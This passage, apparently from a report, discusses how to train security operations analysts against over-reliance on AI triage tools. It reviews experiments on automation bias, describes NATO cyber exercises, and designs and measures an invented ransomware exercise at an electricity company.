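The tool-free scenarios come from Hahn and colleagues, who built a network of 15 virtual machines, attacked it and turned the logs into simple tables. One scenario was a data theft in which the attacker forged login credentials, and the other was a ransomware attack. The students started with a service ticket, a network diagram and a list of who could access what. They had to request any further evidence, and in the first scenario they also had to explain to a researcher why they wanted it. Finally, they wrote a report on what had happened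 and how to repair the damage.

Many students found the signs of the first attack well within the time allowed and asked for more logs to analyse. The researchers conclude that this kind of training can focus on reasoning and that trainees enjoy it. They observed 20 hours of training over five sessions, and only four students took part in both scenarios, so the study does not show whether the skill lasts or carries over to real alerts. A SOC could find out more by giving its junior analysts an unaided test before such training and another several months later.

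## Training that changes how far people rely on automation

Practice without a tool prepares analysts for when it is unavailable, but wrong advice from a working tool is harder to handle. In one process control simulation, people used an aid that had always been right until it either became unavailable or gave a wrong answer. Both failures made their diagnoses slower and less accurate, but the wrong answer reduced accuracy far more.

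Four training methods could prepare people for wrong advice. They act on different terms of the checking rule (q, the chance of a wrong verdict; r, the chance that a check finds the error; c, the cost of checking):

| Method | What the trainee does | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hears that people accept automated output too readily | Makes q seem higher for every verdict alike |
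| Error rates | Learns how often the tool is wrong | Gives q a value |
| Exposure to failures | Works with a tool that sometimes errs, and finds out when it did | Corrects the trainee's sense of q and may raise r through practice |
| Judging first | Records a verdict before seeing the tool's | Raises r, because the trainee has already examined the evidence, but also raises c |

Training can make people check more and still leave them following wrong advice as often as before, so the two effects need separate measurements.

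### Warnings and general courses

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent test from medicine, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

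Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians, while the other 22 received sound advice on all six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the average was 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), includes the statistical analysis plan and is dated about three weeks before the trial began.

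The average understates the effect of wrong recommendations because it includes three cases where the advice was sound. If scores on those cases were unaffected, scores on the three cases with flawed advice fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If they accounted for the whole drop, their scores on the cases with flawed advice fell by about 40 points.

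Twenty hours of general AI training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other physicians.

Skill in the task itself partly protects people from over-relying on automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

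| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a SOC that tested its analysts only with correct automated verdicts would not see the difference between them. Even the most experienced radiologists scored 37 points lower when the suggestion was wrong.

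Horowitz and Kahn found that knowledge of AI affected automation bias in their national security task, but that is not evidence that a course would have the same effect. For SOC analysts, a general AI course is best treated as an introduction, because it cannot replace practice on the alerts they will judge.

### Telling people how often the tool is wrong

The analysts in the phishing triage trial knew the agent's error rates and still accepted almost half of its wrong benign verdicts. Everyone who saw the verdicts also saw these rates, so the trial cannot show whether seeing them changed anyone's behaviour. A low error rate can also be a good reason to accept a verdict, so knowing the rate should not always make people more cautious.

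*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this method. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the design resembles training, in that physicians in the treatment group learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average of three language models from different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of physicians who saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

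The trial cannot separate the effects of the two parts, but the traffic light probably contributed more. A benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it does not show which three recommendations are wrong. It also measures the model's accuracy elsewhere, whereas half of the advice in this trial contained errors. A SOC that wants to teach error rates should therefore use its own figures and break them down by type of alert.

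### Meeting the tool's failures in practice

Exposure to automation failures has the longest record of experiments, mostly in process control. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared it directly with a warning. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system with five subsystems while also doing two smaller tasks. When something failed, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent trends.

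The students first practised finding and managing faults by hand for one session. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail. It worked perfectly throughout the training for half the students, but missed two of ten faults for the other half. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit an experimenter told them how well they had done.

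The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and experience of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

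The percentages for the first miss correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. Two failures during training therefore had an effect that a warning did not. By the second miss the groups were almost level, which suggests that the warned students had learned much the same lesson from one failure during the test.

The benefit did not extend to diagnoses. Before ordering a repair, students in both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74% of students followed it, with little difference between the groups. Students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about one in five of those who followed it had looked at every reading that proved it wrong, so more checking would not have been enough for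 them. Each student received only one false diagnosis, and an experiment with 23 students could have missed a moderate effect of training on this error.

In a companion experiment with 24 participants, researchers at the same Berlin laboratory included false diagnoses in the training instead. People who had experienced these errors then verified diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned about them, but they did not check more when the aid reported no fault. The researchers judged that exposure to failures reduces the risk of following false recommendations but does not eliminate it.

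In a later experiment, forty-five participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or failed to detect them. A week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed one. The training had created differences in trust between the groups, but these disappeared during the test. A trust questionnaire would therefore have been a poor guide to who was prepared for which failure.

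In a SOC, a fault the aid misses resembles a wrong benign verdict, and a false diagnosis resembles a report that blames the wrong program or machine. Analysts trained only on missed attacks may get better at questioning benign verdicts but still accept a false explanation of a real incident. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the tool performs. For a triage agent, these would include wrong benign verdicts, wrong malicious verdicts, explanations that don't fit the log, and proposed actions aimed at the wrong machine.

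### Committing to a judgement first

An analyst who sees the AI's verdict first may search the logs only for evidence that supports it. An analyst who judges first avoids this by having to form a view from the evidence alone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making up their own minds. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

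*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the first design, participants made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence level when the AI was uncertain.

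The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points, but people using them were still much less likely to be right than people who had no AI. The figures pool the three designs, so they don't isolate the effect of deciding first.

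People in the forcing designs did much better when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that they did slightly worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly in about 67% of those pictures, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the value of forcing depends on the tool's error rate. With an AI that was wrong in 5% of pictures instead of 25%, the same people would be right about 65% of the time with forcing and 69% without it.

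A SOC could still prefer the forcing designs at that error rate, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a needless investigation. But requiring a prior judgement on every alert would use up most of the time that automated support saves. The lost time matters less in training, where the trainer can also compare the analyst's first answer with the final one. An analyst who abandons a correct judgement after seeing the tool's verdict needs practice in weighing evidence. An analyst whose first answer was wrong for the same reason as the tool's needs to learn more about the logs.

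The meal experiment measured people's choices while the interface forced them to think. It did not test whether they would keep doing so once advice appeared immediately, which a trainer would want to know. Trainees may also dislike the method. *To Trust or to Think* cites education research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they had learned more from it, but did better in tests after more demanding lessons. Trainees could therefore give higher satisfaction scores to the less effective course.

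### How closely these tasks resemble triage

None of the people in these training experiments worked in security, so the results apply to analysts only to the extent that the tasks are similar. In the spacecraft simulation, as in a SOC, operators watch a system that usually works, other tasks compete for their attention, and they can verify the aid's output only by looking up separate records. But an unnoticed fault in the simulation soon drives temperature or pressure out of range. An intruder tries to avoid any such sign, so analysts would rarely learn from a missed intrusion the way the warned students apparently learned from the first missed fault.

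The physicians' task is closer to an analyst's in other respects. They were professionals who read a language model's prose and compared it with the facts of a case, much as an analyst reads an agent's report. But they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no queue, against about two minutes per email in the phishing triage trial. The meal task used members of the public and had little at stake, so it is useful mainly for what it shows about the order in which people see advice and evidence.

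Wrong advice was also far more common than it should be in a SOC. It affected 21% of the faults in the Berlin test, 25% of the meals, 30% of the later mammograms and 50% of the flawed group's medical cases. An analyst who sees one error in several hundred verdicts has much less reason to stay alert than someone who sees one every few cases, and a training effect measured at the higher error rates may fade at the lower one.

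The most transferable result is probably that people who experience an automation failure learn about that kind of failure. This appeared in more than one experiment, and it fits how analysts work, since looking for evidence a tool missed takes different steps from testing an explanation it gave. The size of any effect on security staff is unknown.

### When training teaches suspicion

Errors planted in training can teach trainees to distrust everything the tool produces. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people more than good experience with it did. A few memorable errors in a session could therefore outweigh months of correct verdicts.

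In the Berlin experiment, students' distrust of the aid's alarms did not spread to its diagnoses, which is somewhat reassuring. But the experiment measured only checking, missed faults and acceptance of a false diagnosis. It did not measure how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so it could not have detected that form of under-reliance.

A course that scores only the planted errors has the same blind spot. In an invented exercise, two trainees each review 20 benign verdicts, ten of them wrong. Both catch eight errors. The first also rejects five of the ten correct verdicts, while the second rejects one. If they behave the same way at work, where 10 of 1,000 benign verdicts are wrong, the results will be:

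| | First trainee | Second trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts rejected | 495 | 99 |
| Time lost at 15 minutes per rejection | about 124 hours | about 25 hours |

Trainers should therefore record both rates before and after the course. Suppose a trainee caught 30% of the tool's errors and rejected 5% of its correct verdicts before the course, then 60% and 35% after it. Both rates have risen by 30 points, so the trainee has probably become more suspicious without becoming much better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

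Exercises have to include a realistic proportion of correct automated verdicts because trainees learn how often to check from how often they find an error. If half the verdicts in an exercise are wrong, trainees learn to expect a 50% error rate. But a fully realistic exercise is impractical when errors are rare. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a session of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. A trainee would need to review about 2,000 verdicts to see 20 errors, which would take 67 hours at two minutes each.

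Trainers can avoid this problem by teaching the two skills separately. Trainees can learn to recognise errors from a set that contains many, provided the trainer tells them that the proportion is artificial and gives the real one. They can then practise choosing which verdicts to check in a longer set with the SOC's own error rate, spread over several weeks of ordinary shifts. A supervisor has to know where the planted errors are, so that no real alert goes unhandled. This sequence follows from the arithmetic and experiments above, but it still needs its own trial.

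Trainees also need feedback both when they accept a wrong verdict and when they reject a correct one. For the university laptop, feedback on an accepted wrong verdict would point to the PowerShell entry that the trainee should have found. If the verdict was correct and the trainee rejected it, feedback would show the record that confirmed a routine update and how long the extra investigation took. Trainees should also hear when they accepted a correct verdict for a good reason, so that discussion isn't limited to cases in which the tool or the trainee failed.

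A trial in a SOC could randomly assign analysts to receive a warning, exposure to failures with feedback, or the same exposure while also making their own judgement first. It would have to retest them on errors that were not in the training and count both kinds of mistake. The retest should come months after the training. In the process control experiments, the longest gap was one week.

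## Cyber resilience exercises that test people together with their tools

The training experiments tested one person's judgement at a time. In a real attack, a tool's verdict an analyst accepts at nine affects what the incident lead knows at ten, and the organisation has to keep essential services running throughout. A cyber resilience exercise can test together the staff, the tool and the procedures that connect them. This makes exercises more realistic than the experiments, but their results are harder to interpret.

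### Three kinds of exercise

In a discussion or tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an attack step by step and participants say what they would do. This format needs no special equipment and suits questions of authority, such as who may switch off the triage tool at night. It is a poor test of how much people rely on the tool, because a facilitator who reads out the tool's verdict that an alert is benign draws everyone's attention to it.

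A cyber-range exercise runs on an isolated copy of a network with working logs and tools. Planners can replay the same recorded attack for every participant, so they know which of the tools' verdicts are wrong and can compare how people respond.

A live-fire exercise adds human opponents. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) explains that "blue teams" defend real systems while a "red team" attacks them in real time. This comes closest to an actual incident, but because attackers can react to what each team does, two teams may face different attacks, and the team with the better result may have had the easier task.

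Technical exercises can also include industrial equipment. For Locked Shields, SANS Institute built a power generation environment with 69 physical control devices and 99 virtual machines. Screens showed how much power the plant was producing. SANS staff had to restore every component to a verified state overnight. Such a reset also lets planners repeat a scenario with another team or a new version of a tool.

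### AI in the large exercises

Two large annual NATO-linked exercises differ in how much they use AI. One is Cyber Coalition, the alliance's own exercise. The 2026 edition ran from 27 November to 4 December, according to Fakti.bg (2026), and participants had to restore damaged capabilities without interrupting ongoing activities. The Irish Times (2026) reports about 1,800 participants, while Fakti.bg reports 1,300.

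Each national team defended a digital version of its own country. The Irish teams, which included 18 people from the electricity company ESB, faced a ransomware threat to the power system, and one team lost control of its part of the simulation for 10 or 15 minutes. Alan Sewell, a lead planner, told The Irish Times, "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," which the newspaper attributes to security and ethical concerns. The ransomware attack would have been a natural setting for testing an AI triage tool.

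Locked Shields is a live-fire exercise run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. In April 2026, 16 teams defended a fictional country against about 8,000 attacks over two days. The Estonian magazine Arvutimaailm (2026) reported that AI tools helped attackers find weaknesses and defenders detect anomalies. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) partly confirms this, stating that academic and industry partners helped integrate AI "across key components of the exercise", but it does not specify which components or who used it. NATO's communications agency (NCIA), which led one of the teams, described the exercise as an opportunity to test new tools, including AI, in *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026).

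Mauno Pihelgas, writing on the website of the software vendor Dynatrace, describes one such test from the final rehearsal in March. A research team that included CCDCOE tried using AI agents for tasks such as sorting alerts and adding context to them. When several machines had the same vulnerability, each agent found it separately and at a different stage. Pihelgas concludes that the agents could have detected it considerably faster by sharing information.

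Other teams have used exercises to try AI for planning. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared plans written by AI agents with those of the 17 human teams at Locked Shields 2025, including which assets each plan protected first and how it allocated people. DVIDS's *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* reports that a US Army team used Google's Gemini to help structure planning problems during a defensive exercise. Comparing an AI plan with a human one can show which is better, but not whether a commander would notice a serious flaw in the AI plan.

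None of these accounts reports how often defenders accepted wrong advice or rejected sound advice from an AI tool.

### Trials of people with defensive agents

Cyber Coalition hosted an AI experiment in 2022, described in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly gave three of six teams a prototype agent that analysed attacks and advised on next steps. Each team had to keep a small simulated power grid running while attacking the other teams. The researchers measured how long systems stayed up and asked the teams for their own assessments.

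Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the agent, reported that all six teams kept their grids online, so this outcome could not distinguish the teams with the agent from those without it. Six teams were also too few for a firm result on any measure. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so even if every team with the agent had outperformed every team without it, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.10.

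The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which ran from March 2022 to March 2025. The engineering company Frazer-Nash led the research. Its *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) describes how researchers built prototypes that let people and defensive agents work together, then evaluated them with military users. They wanted to find out how different degrees of autonomy could build trust and encourage adoption. Frazer-Nash gives no figures for how the users responded. The aim also differs from calibrated reliance, since users who readily adopt a prototype may also accept its mistakes.

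In the same programme, the defence contractor QinetiQ developed a six-phase process for testing whether an agent is safe and fit for purpose. Evaluators repeat the process as developers refine the agent. A SOC would need to test its staff in a similar cycle, because an agent that passes its tests can still make occasional errors that nobody catches.

*Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams* (Du, Prébot and colleagues, 2025) tested people working with cognitive agents, which are programs that model how people make decisions. An earlier study, *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), found that such an agent made decisions similar to those of human defenders against two simulated attackers. A teammate that decides as people do may be easier to work with, but it adds little protection if it also misses the attacks that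 people miss.

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) tested whether extra information helps people defend a small network. Eighty online workers from software and IT services played 40 rounds of a game in which they protected one of six points while an AI attacker targeted one. Half also saw forecasts of how the attack might move, but no recommended action. The forecasts did not reliably increase the amount of data protected. With 40 people in each group, the study had 80% power to detect only differences of at least 0.63 standard deviations, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. Participants also chose which version to play, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

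The attacker in the game could compromise only one of the six points per round, so if all six held equal amounts of data, even the worst defender would have protected 83%. Exercises should therefore use measures that poor decisions can visibly lower. Human players did better than automated defenders in the first ten rounds, worse in the next ten and better again after that, although these differences were small. The average over all rounds hid these changes, so exercises should also report each stage separately.

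### A ransomware exercise at an electricity company

The following exercise is invented. A regional electricity company has 200 substations, which control room staff monitor and switch remotely. Its security operations centre (SOC) has eight analysts and an incident lead. An AI triage tool labels alerts, summarises the evidence and prepares containment actions, such as isolating a machine, for a person to approve. The attackers use ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them.

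Planners build a copy of the company's network on a cyber range and connect it to a simulated grid. They use the same version of the tool throughout the exercise, so that a change in its behaviour can't be mistaken for a change in the staff's. They write an answer key that records whether each alert was caused by malicious activity, which log entry proves it, and how each proposed action would affect the electricity service. A second team of engineers checks the key, because an error in it would make a correct decision look like a mistake.

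| Stage | What happens | What staff should do | Part of cyber resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Analysts judge alerts without the tool | Find attacks from the logs | Anticipate |
| Normal advice | The tool gives correct verdicts | Accept most of them without long checks | Anticipate |
| Wrong benign verdict | The tool clears a real attack | Find the contradicting log entry and escalate | Withstand |
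| Harmful containment proposal | The tool proposes isolating a server that the control room needs | Reject it and choose a narrower action | Withstand |
| Loss of the tool | The tool stops working during the attack | Continue by hand, with the most urgent alerts first | Withstand |
| Recovery of service | Staff restore systems from backups | Choose a clean backup and restore essential services first | Recover |
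| Debriefing | Planners compare decisions with the answer key | Agree on changes, each with an owner and a date | Adapt |

On the first day, each analyst works alone on two sets of 50 recorded alerts, judging one set with the tool and the other without it. Each set contains 15 attacks. Half the analysts have the tool for set A and half for set B, and half of each group start with the tool. At three minutes per alert, the two sets take five hours.

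When the tool is available, it gives 45 correct verdicts and wrongly clears five attacks. The planners scatter these errors among the correct verdicts, so the wrong-verdict stage begins unannounced. They have told analysts that errors are more common than at work, but not which verdicts are wrong. Because the sets are swapped, four analysts judge each of the ten wrongly cleared attacks with the tool's wrong verdict, and the other four judge it without the tool. For every alert, analysts record their decision, the log entry they relied on, and how confident they are.

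On the second day, the staff work as a team. At 09:00 an engineer's laptop runs an obfuscated PowerShell command, and the tool labels the command as part of a software update. An analyst who checks the log can see that it came from an email attachment and isolate the laptop, but the attacker already has a stolen password and continues from another machine. Planners give the attacker this second route so that the team reaches the later stages of the exercise even if it catches the tool's first error.

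At 10:00 the ransomware begins to encrypt files on office computers. The tool recommends isolating three machines. Two are infected, but the third is the server that carries readings from 40 substations to the control room. The tool has misclassified the server's regular data requests as the attacker's traffic. Isolating it would leave control room staff without those readings.

The incident lead should approve the first two actions, reject the third and disable the account with the stolen password. If the lead approves all three, the readings disappear and the planners record how long the team takes to reconnect the server. Pihelgas, who has taken part in Locked Shields for years, says that knowing how to avoid such self-inflicted outages is one of the skills that repeated exercises develop. Without the two sound proposals, a lead who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

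At 11:30 the planners switch the tool off for two hours. Alerts keep arriving, including two caused by the attacker. The team has to notice that verdicts have stopped, tell everyone on shift, and decide which types of alert can wait. A NATO official quoted in The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) stressed the need to withstand disruption to AI-enabled capabilities. A later exercise could use a harder failure, in which the tool loses access to the laptops' logs but keeps marking alerts as benign.

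At 13:30 the team begins recovery. The newest backup is from Sunday night, but according to the logs the intruder first logged in on Saturday, so that backup may contain the intruder's programs. Friday's backup is clean but lacks two days of records. The team should restore the control room's systems first, then the telephone line for reporting power cuts, and billing last. When the tool becomes available again, staff try it on 20 alerts with known answers before they use its verdicts. This test would reveal a serious fault but not a small rise in the tool's error rate.

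The debriefing takes place the next morning. Before the planners reveal the answer key, each participant writes down what they believed at the main decision points and why. This makes it harder for people to convince themselves that they had suspected the attack all along. The planners then show the relevant log entries and discuss correct verdicts that people rejected and right choices made for poor reasons. The results go into a list of changes to the tool, the procedures and the training.

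### What to measure

The exercise needs at least five measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Wrong verdicts and proposals that staff accepted, divided by all the wrong ones they saw |
| Sound advice rejected | Sound verdicts and proposals that staff rejected, divided by all the sound ones they saw |
| Time to override | Minutes from when the contradicting evidence became available until staff rejected the advice or reversed the action |
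| Stated confidence against accuracy | Average stated confidence minus the percentage of decisions that were correct |
| Service kept running | Percentage of service available over the exercise, plus the longest interruption |

Planners should calculate the first two rates separately for malicious verdicts, benign verdicts and proposed actions. They should also compare them with the baseline, because analysts also miss attacks and raise false alarms without a tool. The tool's logs have to separate its own actions from those of people or other security software. Otherwise, planners could credit an analyst with a good decision when the laptop's own protection software isolated the machine.

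Average override times can mislead because they leave out people who never override. Suppose ten people receive the same harmful proposal. Six reject it, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 14 minutes, and four never do. The average for the six is just over 6 minutes, which looks quick. The median for all ten is 11.5 minutes, and reporting it with the four failures gives a fairer picture.

To compare confidence with accuracy, planners can look at all the decisions about which an analyst was equally sure. If an analyst states 90% confidence in 20 decisions and gets 14 right, the analyst is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The Brier score summarises such answers by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. This analyst scores

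(14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.25

which is no better than stating 50% every time. Had the analyst stated 70%, the score would have been 0.21. Planners should also check whether confidence is lower on wrong verdicts that the analyst accepted than on correct ones. If it is the same, the analyst's doubts cannot help a supervisor choose which decisions to review.

A high availability figure can hide a dangerous interruption. If the control room receives no readings from 40 of its 200 substations for 30 minutes of an eight-hour exercise, it still receives 98.75% of its readings overall. Reporting that it lost readings from one-fifth of the substations for half an hour is more informative. The company should decide before the exercise what loss it would consider unacceptable.

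Short quizzes can show whether staff understand the tool. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), a study outside cyber defence in which people and an AI agent carried out missions together, asked participants to predict what the agent would do in three situations. It also paused the mission 12 times to check whether they were keeping track of events, with questions such as where the agent was. In the ransomware exercise, planners could ask analysts to predict the tool's verdict on a few alerts, and ask the incident lead which machines are isolated and who isolated them.

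### How many judgements are enough

The phishing triage trial found miss rates of 17% without the agent's verdict and 46% with a wrong one. A SOC that wants to detect a difference of this size can estimate the number of judgements it needs in each condition with the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.17, p₂ is 0.46 and p̄ is their average, 0.315. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 39 independent judgements per condition.

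Each of the electricity company's eight analysts would judge five of the wrongly cleared attacks with the tool and five without it, giving 40 judgements in each condition. If they missed the attack in 7 judgements without the tool and 18 with it, the difference would be 27.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 8 to 47 points. The tool's wrong verdicts would appear to cause misses, but the size of the effect would be uncertain.

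The calculation assumes independent judgements, but an analyst who misses one attack is more likely to miss another. If separate groups worked with and without the tool, and judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the required number would rise by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. Each group would then need about 70 judgements, or 14 analysts making five each. Having every analyst work both with and without the tool reduces this problem, because differences in general ability largely cancel out. Even so, the result comes from eight people and ten attacks, and may not apply to other staff or other kinds of attack.

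Team decisions provide far less data, because eight analysts who discuss an alert and reach one verdict supply only one judgement. The 16 teams at Locked Shields could supply 40 judgements per condition if eight teams had a tool's verdicts, eight did not, and all met five planted errors. Treating those judgements as independent would again overstate the information, because judgements by the same team are related. The second day of the electricity company's exercise produces only one decision about the harmful isolation. That decision can reveal a weakness, such as a missing telephone number or an undocumented server, but it cannot give a rate.

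Individual scores are also weak evidence. Suppose the company decides to retrain anyone who misses two or more of five planted errors. If an analyst's true miss rate is 46%, the chance of being selected is

1 − 0.54⁵ − 5 × 0.46 × 0.54⁴ = 76%

An analyst whose true miss rate is 17% has a 20% chance of being selected. The rule therefore fails to select about a quarter of those who need help and selects a fifth of those who do not. If only one analyst in five has the higher miss rate, about half of those selected will have the lower one. With 20 planted errors and a cut-off of seven misses, the chance of selection would be 89% for analysts with the higher rate and 4% for those with the lower rate, but few SOCs can spare the time for that many errors in a single exercise. They can combine results from several exercises over a year, provided the tool has not changed much.

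Disciplining staff for such scores would also be counterproductive, because people who expect punishment for accepting a wrong verdict can protect themselves by rejecting every verdict.

### What the results should change

Planners choose the tool's errors in an exercise, so the results do not show how often the tool is wrong in daily work. The SOC has to combine the exercise with a blind review of ordinary verdicts. Suppose the review indicates that 20 of the 10,000 benign verdicts each month are wrong, and analysts look at all of them. If analysts miss 45% of the wrong verdicts, as in the invented results above, nine attacks a month get past both the tool and the analyst. At the baseline miss rate of 17.5%, three or four would.

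The company can then decide whether the remedy lies in permissions, staffing or training:

| Result | Probable cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts find attacks unaided but miss them after a wrong verdict | They give the verdict too much weight | Practise judging first, and review a sample without showing the verdict |
| Analysts miss the same attacks with and without the tool | They cannot interpret the logs | Train them in log analysis before any further AI training |
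| Analysts catch errors but reject many sound verdicts | They distrust the tool too broadly | Give feedback on sound verdicts and show its error rates by type of alert |
| Staff see the error but act late | They lack authority or time | Give the shift standing authority to override, or add staff |
| The lead approves the harmful isolation | The proposal does not show what depends on the server | Remove the tool's permission to isolate such servers until it can show this |

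Some of these changes should not wait for statistical certainty. If isolating a server leaves the control room without readings even once, that is enough reason to protect the server, because the change is easy and the possible harm is large. Giving the tool more autonomy requires stronger evidence. A team that rejects one harmful proposal might still approve the next, so a good result on the second day is not a good reason to let the tool act without approval.

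Switching off the tool during an exercise directly tests staffing. Suppose 120 alerts arrive each hour and the tool normally clears 100 of them. An analyst can examine 20 an hour, so three analysts on shift have time to spare. Without the tool, they can examine only 60 an hour, and after two hours 120 alerts are waiting. The company would need six analysts to keep up. It could call in three more people during an outage, arrange help from another SOC, or decide in advance which alerts to leave. Training could make the three analysts somewhat faster, but it's unlikely to double their speed.

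After retraining, the company should repeat the relevant stage with new planted errors, because staff will remember the old ones. Showing that the miss rate fell from 46% to 17% would take about 39 judgements before the training and 39 after. Showing a fall from 46% to 36% would take nearly 380 each time. A SOC with eight analysts can detect only large improvements on its own, so several SOCs that use the same tool would learn more by running the same exercise and pooling their results.

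### When to repeat the exercise after a model update

Updating the language model behind the tool can change which attacks the tool misses, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old version missed 10 of 200 stored attacks. The new version also misses 10, but only two of them are attacks the old version missed. Analysts who learned to check the old version's weak points will look in the wrong places for the other eight.

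The SOC should first run the new version on stored alerts with known answers, without involving any analysts. The set needs many attacks, because even a tool that misses none of 60 could plausibly have a true miss rate of 5%. The SOC can compare the verdicts, summaries and proposed actions with those of the previous version and then decide how much of the exercise to repeat:

| What changed | What to repeat |
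|---|---|
| Nothing noticeable in the output | Blind review of a sample of live verdicts |
| Wording or display only | The individual stages, with and without the tool |
| Which attacks the tool misses | A briefing on the new weak points, then the individual stages |
| Permissions, or the systems the tool can act on | The whole exercise, including containment and loss of the tool |

A change in wording is on the list because it can affect whether people accept the tool's verdicts, even when the verdicts are identical. Teams should also run the whole exercise after a major change to the network, since isolating a system that was once safe to isolate might now interrupt an essential service. If nothing important has changed, a full exercise once a year seems reasonable, although no study establishes the best interval.

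Cloud vendors may update a model without asking their customers. A SOC should require notice of updates in its contract and, if possible, keep the old version available until it has tested the new one. It should also record the model version with every verdict so that it can tell whether a rise in missed attacks began with an update.

### Whether exercises improve calibration at work

None of the exercises described here has shown that operators rely on their tools more appropriately after they return to work. The 2022 Cyber Coalition experiment measured uptime and collected teams' views, and the published accounts of Locked Shields describe what the teams did during the event. To show an improvement at work, researchers would have to measure how analysts respond to wrong and sound advice before the exercise and in the months after it.

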